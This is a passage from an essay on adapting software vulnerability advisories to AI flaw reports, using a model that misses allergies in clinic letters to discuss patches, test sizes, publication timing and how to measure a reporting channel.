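Longpre and Appel say a flaw in one AI system is often present in similar ones, so they want AI flaw reports to borrow from this practice. A disclosure coordination centre could send warnings to everyone affected. But several parts of a software advisory have no good equivalent when the failure is a missing allergy.

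The first difficulty is identifying which versions are affected. Even if a clinic knew that its product contained Gemma, the vendor's fine-tuning might have removed the fault or made it worse. A useful warning would therefore include test letters so vendors could check their own versions.

The repair is also harder to isolate. A programmer can often correct a few lines of code and leave the rest alone, but further training can affect a model's answers to unrelated requests. The training may also fail. Soligo and colleagues first trained Gemma on calm replies alone, which did not reduce its frustration and in one variant slightly increased it. Training it to prefer calm replies over frustrated ones did reduce the frustration, but when the researchers started the repaired model partway through an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated.

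A developer also needs a large test to show that it has fixed the fault. If the new version summarised 300 test letters without an omission, the developer could be 95% confident only that the fault affected fewer than one such letter in 100, the old version's rate. To show with the same confidence that the fault had become ten times rarer, the developer would need about 3,000 letters without an omission.

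A LoRA addition might be the closest thing to a patch. *Gemma Needs Help* used one for its repair, and adding to only six of the model's layers worked nearly as well as adding to all of them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an addition at the rank used there, 64, contains 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 numbers, about 3% of the original. A developer could publish the addition as a file for operators to apply to their own copies. It might not work on a copy that a vendor had fine-tuned, so each vendor would have to test it.

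An advisory for the clinics might state that the model misses about one in 100 allergies listed below a signature. It might recommend moving that text to the top of the letter before summarising it, and checking each summary against the patient's record until a new version arrives. The vendors could make both changes in their own software within days, without altering the model's weights.

When to publish a warning depends on the flaw. Longpre and Appel point out that publishing a transferable flaw before companies repair it can increase the risk, because attackers may be able to use it against many systems. An attacker could do very little with a missing allergy, and delay would leave patients at risk, so there is a strong case for publishing that warning immediately.

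### How to tell whether a channel works

The best measure of improvement in the small model is how often the versions that clinics use omit an allergy. Comparing the model's output with patients' records could automate most of the counting. The number of reports or fixes wouldn't show that either model had improved. The vendors should also record when each fault was first reported, when a fix was released and when each clinic installed it. A long delay before the release would point to a problem at the developer, and a long delay after it to one at the vendors or clinics. Tests on unrelated tasks would show whether the fix had caused new mistakes.

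The developer could run the clinics' test letters on its frontier model before and after a change in training, keeping some letters out of the training data so that the model couldn't memorise them. The developer should also record whether it already knew about the weakness. A report that only confirms a known problem may help the developer set priorities, but it doesn't show that small models reveal anything new.

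A fault may also disappear because the next model is better in general. To separate this from the effect of reporting, the organisation that runs the channel could take 100 confirmed but harmless faults, such as awkward formatting. It would report a random 50 immediately and hold back the rest until the developer released its next version. If the developer fixed 60% of the reported faults and only 30% of the others, a trial of this size would detect the difference nearly nine times in ten. The organisation should run the comparison separately for the small and large models, since the channel could easily improve one but not the other.
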